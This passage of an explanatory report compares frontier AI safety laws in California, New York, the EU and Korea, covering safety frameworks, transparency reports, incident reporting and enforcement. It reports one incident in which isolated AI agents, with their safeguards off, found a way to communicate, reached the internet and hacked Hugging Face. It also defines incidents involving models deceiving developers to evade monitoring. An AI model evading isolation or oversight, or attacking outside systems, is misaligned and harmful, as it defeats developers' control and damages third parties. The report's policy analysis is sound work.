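- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets two conditions, one on the amount of harm and one on what the model does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists mass casualties as one of four alternatives, which makes the definition look much broader than it is. For example, helping someone make a poison that could kill five people is not a catastrophic risk, because the harm is too small.

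The definition leaves out some serious harms. If a model runs a scam that takes $1,000 from each of two million people, the total is $2 billion, but the developer could argue that these are two million separate incidents. An attack in which hackers use a model but direct every step themselves probably falls outside the definition too, because it has human oversight. A campaign to mislead voters probably falls outside it as well. The EU code covers more, since its signatories must also assess the risk of large-scale manipulation and it sets no minimum number of deaths.

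Both state laws exclude lawful activity of the federal government and harm involving other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. They also exclude information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. A developer therefore can't dismiss a risk because a rival's chatbot already gives the same dangerous instructions.

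### What the state laws require in a framework

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards based on the results
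- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that the company carries out these processes
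- managing catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

The last of these covers unreleased models, so the lab can't wait until release to consider a model that its engineers already use to write code.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies this list almost word for word, but the sentence introducing the list is different.

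| Clause | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Matters to cover | Ten | The same ten |
| Detail | Describes how the developer "approaches" them | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" them |
| Review | At least once a year | Same |
| Material changes | Publish, with a justification, within 30 days | Same |
| Redactions | For listed reasons, with an explanation | Same |
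| False or misleading statements | Banned | Same |
| Further rules | No broad power for the state agency | The new office can issue regulations |

The law firm Davis Polk writes that both laws require a detailed description, but only New York's contains those words. One general sentence on each of the ten matters might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's. The word "handles" in New York's law also suggests that developers must describe what they actually do, while a statement of their general approach might be enough in California.

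No court has decided how much detail a framework must include. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's office can adopt regulations "as needed", so the office may settle the question. The lab will publish its framework on one website for readers in California and New York, so it makes sense to write all of it to New York's standard.

### Updates, redactions and false statements

Both state laws require the developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The developer can therefore decide after a review that nothing needs to change.

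If a developer makes a material modification to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. Neither law defines "material". Doubling the level of risk at which the developer stops a release would surely count and correcting an email address surely wouldn't, but many changes fall between the two. The developer doesn't need anyone's approval for a change.

The 30-day window for publishing changes could also cause trouble. Suppose the lab relaxes a threshold on 1 March, releases a model under the new rule on 2 March and publishes the change on 30 March. It would meet the deadline, but for four weeks the public would be reading a promise the lab no longer followed. A court might decide that the published version was still binding on 2 March. The lab can avoid the problem by publishing the change before applying it.

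A developer may redact parts of the framework if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full text for five years. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) that developers will have to balance publication against the risk of revealing trade secrets.

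A good redaction note might read: "We have removed the names of three laboratory techniques that our test covers, because the list could help someone build a weapon." The reader then knows what is missing and can judge whether the reason is plausible, whereas "Redacted for security reasons" gives only a reason.

No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their framework. The ban applies to statements outside the framework too, so it could cover an interview or a blog post. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. If an executive said that the lab had finished its tests, and sincerely believed it but hadn't asked anyone, the statement might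 be in good faith but not reasonable.

### The EU code's framework

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's code turns this into a framework that signatories must keep "state-of-the-art". Besides describing its processes for assessing and reducing risk, a signatory must include:

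- the points during development at which it will run extra tests, and why it chose them
- measurable risk tiers, with at least one that the model hasn't reached yet
- the safeguards it will need at each tier
- an estimate of when its models will reach the next tier, with the assumptions behind it
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead
- who is responsible for managing the risks
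- how it will update the framework

The forecast has no equivalent in the American laws. It gives the AI Office some warning and makes it harder for a lab to say that it didn't expect a dangerous capability.

The signatory must approve its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model meets the criteria for systemic risk. It must give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of approving it. If the San Francisco lab plans a release in the EU on 1 March 2027, it must approve the framework by 15 February and hand it over by 22 February.

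The AI Office also receives every update within five business days, with a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. Signatories must assess the framework every 12 months after the model's release, or sooner if they have reason to think that it no longer works or that they aren't following it. The assessment must record any cases in which the company didn't follow its framework since the last assessment, and the reasons. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require developers to publish anything like that.

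The public gets much less, because signatories publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They needn't publish a summary if all their models are about as safe as a suitable reference model, or safer. This may hardly matter for an American lab, because Europeans can read the framework it publishes for California. But a European lab that stayed out of the United States could disclose nearly everything in its framework only to the AI Office.

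A developer without a safety framework can adapt the public domain example by the research organisation METR (2025). The example is based mainly on the EU code, though METR warns that it may not fully comply with the code.

### Korea's Article 32

Article 32 of Korea's AI Basic Act applies to the very large models described earlier. The operator must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI system's life and have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT but doesn't have to publish them, so the Act has no equivalent of the American rules on public updates and redactions.

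Oddly, this means that a small company selling high-impact AI for screening loans must post the main points of its risk plan, while the developer of a far more powerful model only has to report to the ministry.

So far the duty may have had little effect. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the Korean government believed no model, in Korea or abroad, met the criteria. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so that assessment needs checking again against all of the decree's criteria, not just computing power.

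### One paragraph under four laws

Suppose the San Francisco lab's framework has this paragraph about biological weapons:

> Before releasing a model, we test whether it helps people without specialist training plan the production of a dangerous virus. Sixty biology students attempt the task, half with the model and half with only a search engine. If the model raises the average score by 15 percentage points or more, it has reached our biology threshold, and we will not release it or use it widely inside the company until our filters block at least 99 percent of 2,000 test requests for such help. An outside laboratory repeats both tests. Our chief risk officer, who runs no research or product team, decides whether the model has passed.

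A vaguer lab might write this:

> We take biological risks very seriously. We evaluate our models regularly and may consider additional safeguards, as appropriate, if we identify severe risks. We may also consult outside experts.

| Law | Specific paragraph | Vague paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Passes for thresholds, safeguards, review and third parties | Doubtful: describes an approach of sorts, but no threshold |
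| New York RAISE Act | Probably detailed enough | Probably fails, because it gives no detail |
| EU code | Nearly passes: needs reasons for the threshold, a safety margin and a forecast | Fails: nothing is measurable or justified |
| Korea, Article 32 | Good basis for the submission, which must add the results | Tells the ministry nothing about how the lab manages the risk |

Besides the specific paragraph, the lab's framework would have to cover the other matters on the states' list, such as how the lab protects its model weights.

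To satisfy the EU code, it could add:

> We chose 15 points because the experts we consulted thought a smaller gain would not let a student complete the work. Our test is imprecise, so we apply the safeguards once the measured gain reaches 5 points. We expect our models to reach the threshold between June 2027 and June 2028.

The margin matters because tests on a few dozen people are noisy. Suppose the students' scores typically differ from their group's average by about 20 points (the standard deviation) and the model appears to raise the average by 12. With 30 students in each group, the standard error of that difference is:

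√(20²/30 + 20²/30) ≈ 5.2 points

The true gain could then plausibly be from about 2 to 22 points. A lab that looked only at the 12-point estimate would release the model without the filters, although the true gain might well be over the threshold.

A reader can test each promise in a real framework by asking whether an outsider with access to the lab's records could tell if the lab had kept it. The outsider could check whether an outside laboratory had repeated the tests, but no record could show that a lab had failed to "consider additional safeguards, as appropriate".

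### What the developer decides

The most important choice in a framework is how dangerous a model may be before its developer has to act, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave that choice to the developer. The lab could have set its biology threshold at 25 points instead of 15. A model with a gain of 17 points would then need no extra filters, and the framework would be just as lawful.

The developer also decides what happens when a model reaches the threshold. It can commit to delaying the release, or only to holding a meeting. It must describe how it uses third parties, but the laws don't specify how independent those parties must be or what they must be allowed to see.

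A developer can even remove its thresholds after a model has exceeded them. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests, and the final framework in August left them out (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). This happened before SB 53 applied. Today a developer that did the same to a published framework would have to justify the change, but could still make it.

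EU signatories have less freedom. They must justify their risk tiers, include a safety margin and go ahead with a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. They still write the first definition of "acceptable" themselves, but the AI Office sees their full reasoning and can question it.

### How good the published frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework got 0 percent on a criterion it didn't mention, 50 percent for decent information with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. Phrases like "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

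| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score was 18 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent for stating how much risk they would accept, and almost nothing for looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified. Most had no executive with the job that the chief risk officer has in the invented paragraph.

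These scores are low partly because the standard is high. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods, and the researchers call their benchmark aspirational. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 percent, which may be a better comparison. That is three times the median score, and each of those commitments has already been put in writing by at least one company.

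The scores measure what companies promise, so a lab can score lower or higher than its actual safety practices deserve, depending on how much it writes and how well. A company could also earn points by promising a test that doesn't work. G42 came third, but SaferAI had helped it write its framework. The scores describe 2025, so they don't cover Anthropic's new policy of February 2026 or the documents that developers wrote specifically for SB 53.

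### How frameworks have changed since SB 53

In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. The company said in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, when it added a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its voluntary Preparedness Framework, according to the website TensorFeed.

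Readers now have to check whether a document is a company's voluntary policy or the framework it published under California's law. The company can revise its voluntary policy as it likes, and California can hold it only to the published framework. But if the company falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy, it could still break the law by making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

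Companies often don't tell readers what they have changed. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of published frameworks, commitment by commitment, and then looked at whether the developer's own account of the revision would have told a reader about each change. Eight revisions came with such an account and contained 392 material changes:

- Developers didn't mention 118 of them (30 percent) at all.
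- They only hinted at another 134 (34 percent), for instance by saying that they had made some safeguards "less prescriptive" without saying which.
- They properly announced the remaining 140 (36 percent).

An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that speeds up research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The new version compared progress only with "historical rates", which is much harder to test, though the announcement said that DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions.

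Zhu traced twelve revisions, including four that xAI published without an account of the changes. Across all twelve, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers failed to properly announce 70 percent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of the strengthened ones.

SB 53 doesn't seem to have fixed this. Developers failed to properly announce 60 percent of changes in the three accounted revisions before the law took effect, and 67 percent in the five after. Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law made things worse, but they do suggest that a duty to justify changes doesn't by itself get developers to list them.

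Anthropic's February 2026 revision had 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment and four strengthened one. Anthropic moved some promises about security audits to its compliance framework without mentioning it in the announcement. Zhu groups such moves with the weakenings, which is debatable because a promise may be worth more in a document that California can enforce, but leaving them out doesn't change the 75 percent. Meta's 2026 revision, by contrast, added 57 commitments and strengthened slightly more of the old ones than it weakened.

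One clear weakness of the study is that Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding and all of the independent checks, while Zhu, who wrote the coding rules, made the final decisions. On a sample of 50 commitments, two other Claude models found somewhat fewer poorly announced changes than Zhu did (52 and 55 percent, compared with 58). The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the overall pattern is probably right.

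Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Developers could also publish a redline, a copy with all the edits marked, as Anthropic has done for five of its seven revisions. A redline shows every edit, but readers still have to pick out the important ones. Until a law requires either, anyone checking a framework should save a copy of each version. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so only people who have copies of them can check the changelog.

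### Promises that companies write themselves

Critics say the state laws hold companies only to promises they write themselves. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that managing catastrophic risk takes proven capabilities and verified compliance, and that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intent". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, observes that the states' most demanding bills failed and that the ones that became law mostly mirror what the industry was already doing.

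Anthropic, which supported SB 53, replies that this is still worth having. Before the law, a company could drop its safety practices whenever its models became more capable or competition got tougher. Now, it argues, companies can't abandon them quietly. Another defence is that nobody yet knows the best way to test for these risks, so if legislators had fixed a threshold in 2025, it might have been useless by 2026.

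Both sides have a point. A lab that promises an outside test and skips it now risks a penalty, which it didn't under a voluntary policy. But the law does little to deter a lab from weakening the promise instead. Zhu's figures also suggest that developers still make changes quietly, because they leave most changes out of their own accounts or mention them only vaguely.

New York's requirement for detail counters developers' incentive to promise little, and regulations specifying what a threshold must look like would do the same. Neither would help much unless someone checks whether developers do what they wrote. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual audits by independent assessors.

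### Clauses about competitors

Some frameworks let the developer relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar ones. People in the field call these marginal-risk clauses because they are based only on the risk that one more model would add.

A reasonable argument for them is that if a rival's model already helps anyone build a weapon on request, withholding a second such model may protect hardly anyone. The lab that withheld it would lose customers and influence to its less careful rival.

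But if every lab may follow the riskiest competitor, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Small additions can also build up. Suppose each lab allows itself to release any model that adds no more than 5 percent to the risk from models already available. After 15 such releases, the total risk would be:

1.05^15 ≈ 2.08 times the original level

Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across labs. Under such frameworks, labs could together double the risk even if each one kept its promise.

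The AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories of the EU code on 17 July 2026. According to Uuk, its position was that a company may invoke one only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedural safeguards. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* gives a similar account. The AI Office therefore accepts such clauses, but a sentence like "we may adjust our safeguards in response to competitors" probably isn't enough. A signatory would do better to state what evidence it needs about the rival's model, who makes the decision and when it will tell the AI Office. It must also still find its own model's risks acceptable before going ahead, whatever the rival does.

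SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't mention competitor clauses. A lab can write one into its framework, and if it later drops a safeguard under that clause, it is still complying with the framework.

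## Reporting on each model and on incidents

A safety framework covers all of a developer's models, so readers learn little from it about any one model. When the San Francisco lab releases a model, SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require it to publish a transparency report on that model. Some information, including incident reports and summaries of the risks from models the lab uses internally, goes only to state officials.

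### What the transparency report contains

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website, whatever its revenue. The text of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, lists the contents:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
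- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, carried out under its safety framework
- the results
- how far third-party evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to follow its framework for this model

California's list is the same, so one report can serve both states. Only large developers must provide the risk summaries, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* doesn't mention when it lists them. A lab with $20 million in revenue could therefore release a very powerful model with a one-page report that doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks.

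The developer must publish the report before or when it deploys the model. Deploying a model means letting outsiders use, change or copy it, or build it into their own software. Giving the model to outside testers doesn't count if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Selling early access to a dozen companies probably counts, even if the public can't use the model yet.

Developers may put this information in a larger document, such as a system card, the report that labs commonly publish with a new model. They can redact it for the same reasons they can redact a framework.

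Neither state requires the report to cover the training data, the number of parameters, bias or everyday errors. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases or substantially modifies a model, but not when new information about the model emerges. If researchers discover in June that a model released in March can help design a weapon, the developer doesn't have to issue a new transparency report, though it must still avoid misleading statements about the risk.

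### When a changed model needs a new report

A "substantially modified version" of an existing model also needs a report, but neither law defines the term. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Smaller developers don't need a framework, so outsiders may not know what test they use.

Correcting a model's tone would hardly count as a substantial change, but training that makes it much better at finding security flaws surely would. A sensible test is whether the change could make the last report wrong. For example, adding video output to a model reported as producing only text changes one of the required items. If more training might change the risk test results, the developer should repeat the tests and publish the new results.

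Developers should compare the new version with the last one they reported on, not with the previous update. Suppose the lab's biology test showed a gain of 3 points when it published its report, and each monthly update adds 3 more. No single update looks substantial. After four of them the gain is:

3 + (4 × 3) = 15 points

That is the lab's threshold for a dangerous model, yet the public would still be reading a report that gives a gain of 3.

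### A thin report and an informative one

The laws require only summaries, so two developers could run the same tests and publish very different amounts of detail. The table shows how the San Francisco lab might fill in the most important items.

| Item | Thin answer | Informative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | "General-purpose assistance" | Office work and coding; not tested for medical advice |
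| Assessments | "We assessed catastrophic risks under our framework" | Names each test, and whether the lab ran it on the final version of the model |
| Results | "The model did not reach our thresholds" | Students' scores rose by 12 points; the true gain could be from 2 to 22; the threshold is 15 |
| Third parties | "External experts took part" | Names the laboratory, its time with the model and its conclusion |
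| Other steps | "We followed our framework" | Filters blocked 1,986 of 2,000 test requests; the chief risk officer approved the release |

The thin answers might be lawful, since each is a summary of a kind. But a reader couldn't tell from them that the model came close to the biology threshold, or that the test was too imprecise to show whether the model had crossed it. "External experts took part" could describe a month of testing or a single phone call. The law requires a developer to disclose the involvement of outsiders but doesn't require it to involve any, so a developer that used none can report that.

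A reader can start by comparing the report with the framework. The report should give a result for every risk that the developer promised to assess. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, made such a complaint about OpenAI's Astra models in September 2026. The group said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and hadn't done so.

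If OpenAI made that commitment in its SB 53 framework, it could have broken the law both by leaving required summaries out of the transparency report and by failing to follow its own framework. If the commitment was only in a voluntary policy, the case against it is weaker. A developer that never promised to assess loss of control would have had less to publish and might have avoided the complaint.

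### What the EU and Korea ask for instead

Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models send a Model Report to the AI Office, not to the public. The AI Office also receives the full framework, so it can compare the two documents without the redactions that readers in California face. Europeans who want to know how a model performed in its tests will usually have to read the model's American transparency report.

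Korea's ministry receives the results of risk management for very large models. It may have received little or nothing so far, because the government thought in January 2026 that no model met the criteria.

### Models used only inside the company

A developer that never releases a model doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that labs often run more advanced models internally than the ones they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

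He gives an example from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, and had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

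SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to the new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York.

Developers normally report every three months. According to the text in AGORA, a developer in California can set a different "reasonable" schedule by notifying the state in writing. In New York, the office has to agree to the change.

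Three months is a long time in AI development. If the lab sends a summary on 31 March and begins using a much stronger model on 1 April, the state may not hear about the new risk until the end of June. By then the model could have written a large part of the lab's code. The lab also only has to send summaries of its assessments, not a list of the models it uses, so officials may not know about a model it hasn't assessed.

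### Registering in New York

New York requires large frontier developers to register, while SB 53 doesn't. The state's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, known as DIGIT, opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027. From that day, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

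The statement must give the developer's names, its main address, its offices in New York and three contact people. It must also identify owners, but the rule depends on the type of company:

- A privately held developer lists everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more, and everyone who did so in the past five years.
- A publicly traded developer lists only those who own 50 percent or more.

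An investor who sold a 6 percent stake in a private lab four years ago must therefore be on the list, but a founder who holds 40 percent of a publicly traded company need not be. This may be because large shareholders of publicly traded companies usually have to disclose their stakes under securities law anyway.

Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

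Registered developers also pay the office's costs in "pro rata shares", but the Act does not specify the basis for those shares. If the office cost $12 million a year and ten developers registered, equal shares would be $1.2 million each. Shares based on revenue would shift most of the cost to the largest technology groups. The office will probably have to set the basis by regulation.

DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements, leaving out their contact people. The list should make it easier for outsiders to find out whom the law covers, which is otherwise hard. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the portal is behind a login, and neither the law nor the state's November announcement named any registered company.

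It is less clear whether the public can find out who the owners are. The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the public records law but doesn't mention ownership statements. A journalist could request the statements, though a company might claim one of the general exemptions for confidential business information.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Both states use the same four definitions of a critical safety incident:

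- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

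The fourth definition is the only one that doesn't require harm. It excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it, so a lab can run these tests without having to report each time the model deceives it.

These definitions exclude many events that most people would call serious. If a foreign government steals the weights of the world's most powerful model, the theft alone is not reportable, because nobody has been hurt. If an AI agent breaks into a company and causes $200 million in damage, the loss is below the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk, so the incident probably isn't reportable either unless someone is injured.

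Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. The law's fourth definition of a critical safety incident comes closest to covering the attack. Its exception for tests might not have applied, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. But the agents would also have had to deceive OpenAI, and finding an unguarded way to communicate isn't obviously deception. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

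A broader definition would have drawbacks too. If labs had to report every attempt by a model to get around a restriction, they might send in thousands of trivial reports, and officials could miss the important ones. Removing the injury requirement for stolen weights would not cause this problem, since such thefts should be rare.

### The deadlines

California's deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days and New York's is 72 hours, but the two periods start at different moments. Both states also have a 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Many summaries compare the 15 days with the 72 hours, and they often leave out the 24-hour rule and the different starting points.

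| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that it happened, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same |
| New information later | Developer may amend its report | Same |
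| Incidents with less powerful models | Reporting encouraged | No provision |
| Reporting under an approved federal rule instead | Allowed, with no copy to the state | Allowed, but the state gets a copy at the same time |

Telling the police within 24 hours doesn't replace the report to the state. The last row would apply in a state only after that state approved a federal rule at least as strict as its own. If California approved one, its officials might never receive the reports.

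The incident report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event was connected with internal use of a model. Developers may amend the report but don't have to, so officials could be left with an early and incomplete account. New York's office can fix this by regulation, because the RAISE Act lets it require further information after an incident.

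A developer may know little about an incident if someone else has modified its model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which Governor Hochul accepts that a report on such a model may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The final text does not include this statement, but nothing in it prevents a developer from explaining what it doesn't know.

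### A theft that leads to injuries

Suppose thieves steal the weights of the San Francisco lab's model in February 2027 and later use it to attack a chemical plant.

| Time | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| Monday 22 February, 9:00 | Engineers discover that someone has copied the weights |
| Tuesday 2 March, 14:00 | Police tell the lab that thieves used the model to attack the plant, that a leak has injured three workers and that the thieves are threatening a second plant |
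| Wednesday 3 March, 14:00 | Deadline for warning a suitable authority, under both laws |
| Friday 5 March, 14:00 | Deadline for reporting to New York |
| Wednesday 17 March | Deadline for reporting to California |

For the first eight days, neither law requires the lab to report the theft. Even the 24-hour rule doesn't clearly apply, because it covers dangers from a "critical safety incident", and on a literal reading a theft becomes one only after somebody is hurt. If the thieves had threatened the first plant on 23 February, the lab could have argued that these laws didn't require it to warn anyone. Other laws might have required a warning, and a responsible lab would have called the police anyway.

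On 2 March, the lab might doubt that the thieves used its model. Under New York's law, it couldn't wait for certainty, because a reasonable belief is enough to start the reporting period. In California, the lab could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when its own investigation confirmed the link. If that happened on 9 March, its deadline would move to 24 March, though a court might reject the argument.

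The lab could send New York this report:

> On 22 February 2027, we discovered that thieves had copied the weights of our frontier model. On 2 March, police told us that the thieves had used the model to take over a chemical plant's controls, causing a leak that injured three workers. This was unauthorised access to model weights that resulted in bodily injury. The incident was not associated with our internal use of the model. We have not yet established how the thieves got in.

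By contrast, a report that "a security event affected one of our models and we are investigating" would be deficient because it doesn't give a date or explain why the event qualifies. An official couldn't tell whether the event was a failed login or an attack on a chemical plant.

The incident would not meet the definition of catastrophic risk, since only three people were injured and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. It is still reportable because the definition for stolen weights requires only that someone is hurt.

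### Who may read the reports

| Document | Public | State officials |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Yes, with redactions | Yes |
| Internal-use summary | No | A restricted group |
| Incident report | No | Yes, and other authorities if the office shares it |
| New York ownership statement | Names of the registered developers; the rest is unclear | Yes |

California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments from its public records law. New York intends to do the same, but its text appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts the summaries sent "pursuant to" section 1421, although the duty to send them is in section 1422. The error probably comes from copying California's law, which puts that duty in the same section as the framework. Someone could use the error to argue that the summaries are public records, but a court would more likely follow the obvious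 intention, especially since the Act also requires officials to protect the summaries from unauthorised access.

The public will get only yearly reports with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, from 2027 in California and from 2028 in New York. With so few frontier developers, it will be hard to make these reports both anonymous and useful. If a state receives two incident reports in a year and one concerns an attack that was in the news, any detail about it would identify the company, so officials may publish little more than the number of incidents.

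There are good reasons to keep some details secret. A full account of how thieves stole a model's weights could help others repeat the theft, and companies may write more frankly if their competitors can't read the result. But other labs could use the information to close the same gap in their security, and people living near a plant that an AI system attacked have an obvious interest in knowing. The laws don't distinguish between dangerous technical details and the fact that an incident happened. A short public notice, published after the developer had fixed the weakness, would disclose the incident without revealing those details.

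Members of the public can also report incidents to California and New York. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. California also lets officials pass on reports from whistleblowers at frontier developers, which could reveal incidents that a company did not disclose.

### Sharing reports between states

New York's office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", which seems broad enough to include other states. It must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. California officials may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. California's provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries, and "state agencies" most naturally means the state's own.

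Narayan proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential AI safety reports with other states. This is practical because New York chose a financial regulator to run its AI office, and he argues that it needs no new legislation. Illinois will also have information to share. Its SB 315, which imposes similar duties and requires independent audits, takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

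Sharing would help most with incidents reported to one state first. In the example of the stolen weights, New York could pass on the lab's report on 5 March, twelve days before California's deadline. Sharing would help less with internal-use summaries if California can't send its own in return.

Confidentiality is the main difficulty in sharing these reports. New York exempts the reports it sends to other authorities from its own public records law, but it can't change the records law of the state that receives them. Before sending a report, the office would need to know that the other state could keep it confidential.

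Officials also need enough expertise to judge what they receive. Chip Dispatch reports that New York has set up a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in backing, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. If the centre can test a model itself, New York won't have to rely only on the developer's summary of its own results.

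## Enforcement, penalties and the threat of federal preemption

Public officials enforce all four laws, and people who think a company has broken one can usually do little more than complain to those officials. For a single failure, the EU could fine a very large developer hundreds of millions of euros, while Korea's maximum fine is about $20,000. Congress could override the California and New York laws.

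### Who enforces the EU AI Act

Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, which check most of the AI systems on its territory. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The European Union's Digital Omnibus also made it the only supervisor of AI systems in two groups:

- systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, with exceptions such as regulated products and critical infrastructure
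- systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine

The San Francisco lab therefore answers to the AI Office for both its model and its chatbot. The Berlin start-up answers to a German authority because it built its bot on another company's model, and the Madrid bank answers to a Spanish authority because it only uses a vendor's tool.

If the AI Office suspects that one of these systems breaks the law, it can demand information, order the company to explain the system, and inspect the company's premises in the EU. Inspectors may copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They need a judge's permission where national law requires it, but the judge can't review whether the investigation is necessary.

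A company can offer commitments to end an investigation. The AI Office may make them binding and close the case, then reopen it if the company breaks them. As with a safety framework in California, the company writes the commitments it has to keep, but the AI Office can reject any that are too weak.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to use separate powers over general-purpose models. It can request documents, test a model itself and require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model.

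### Who enforces the other three laws

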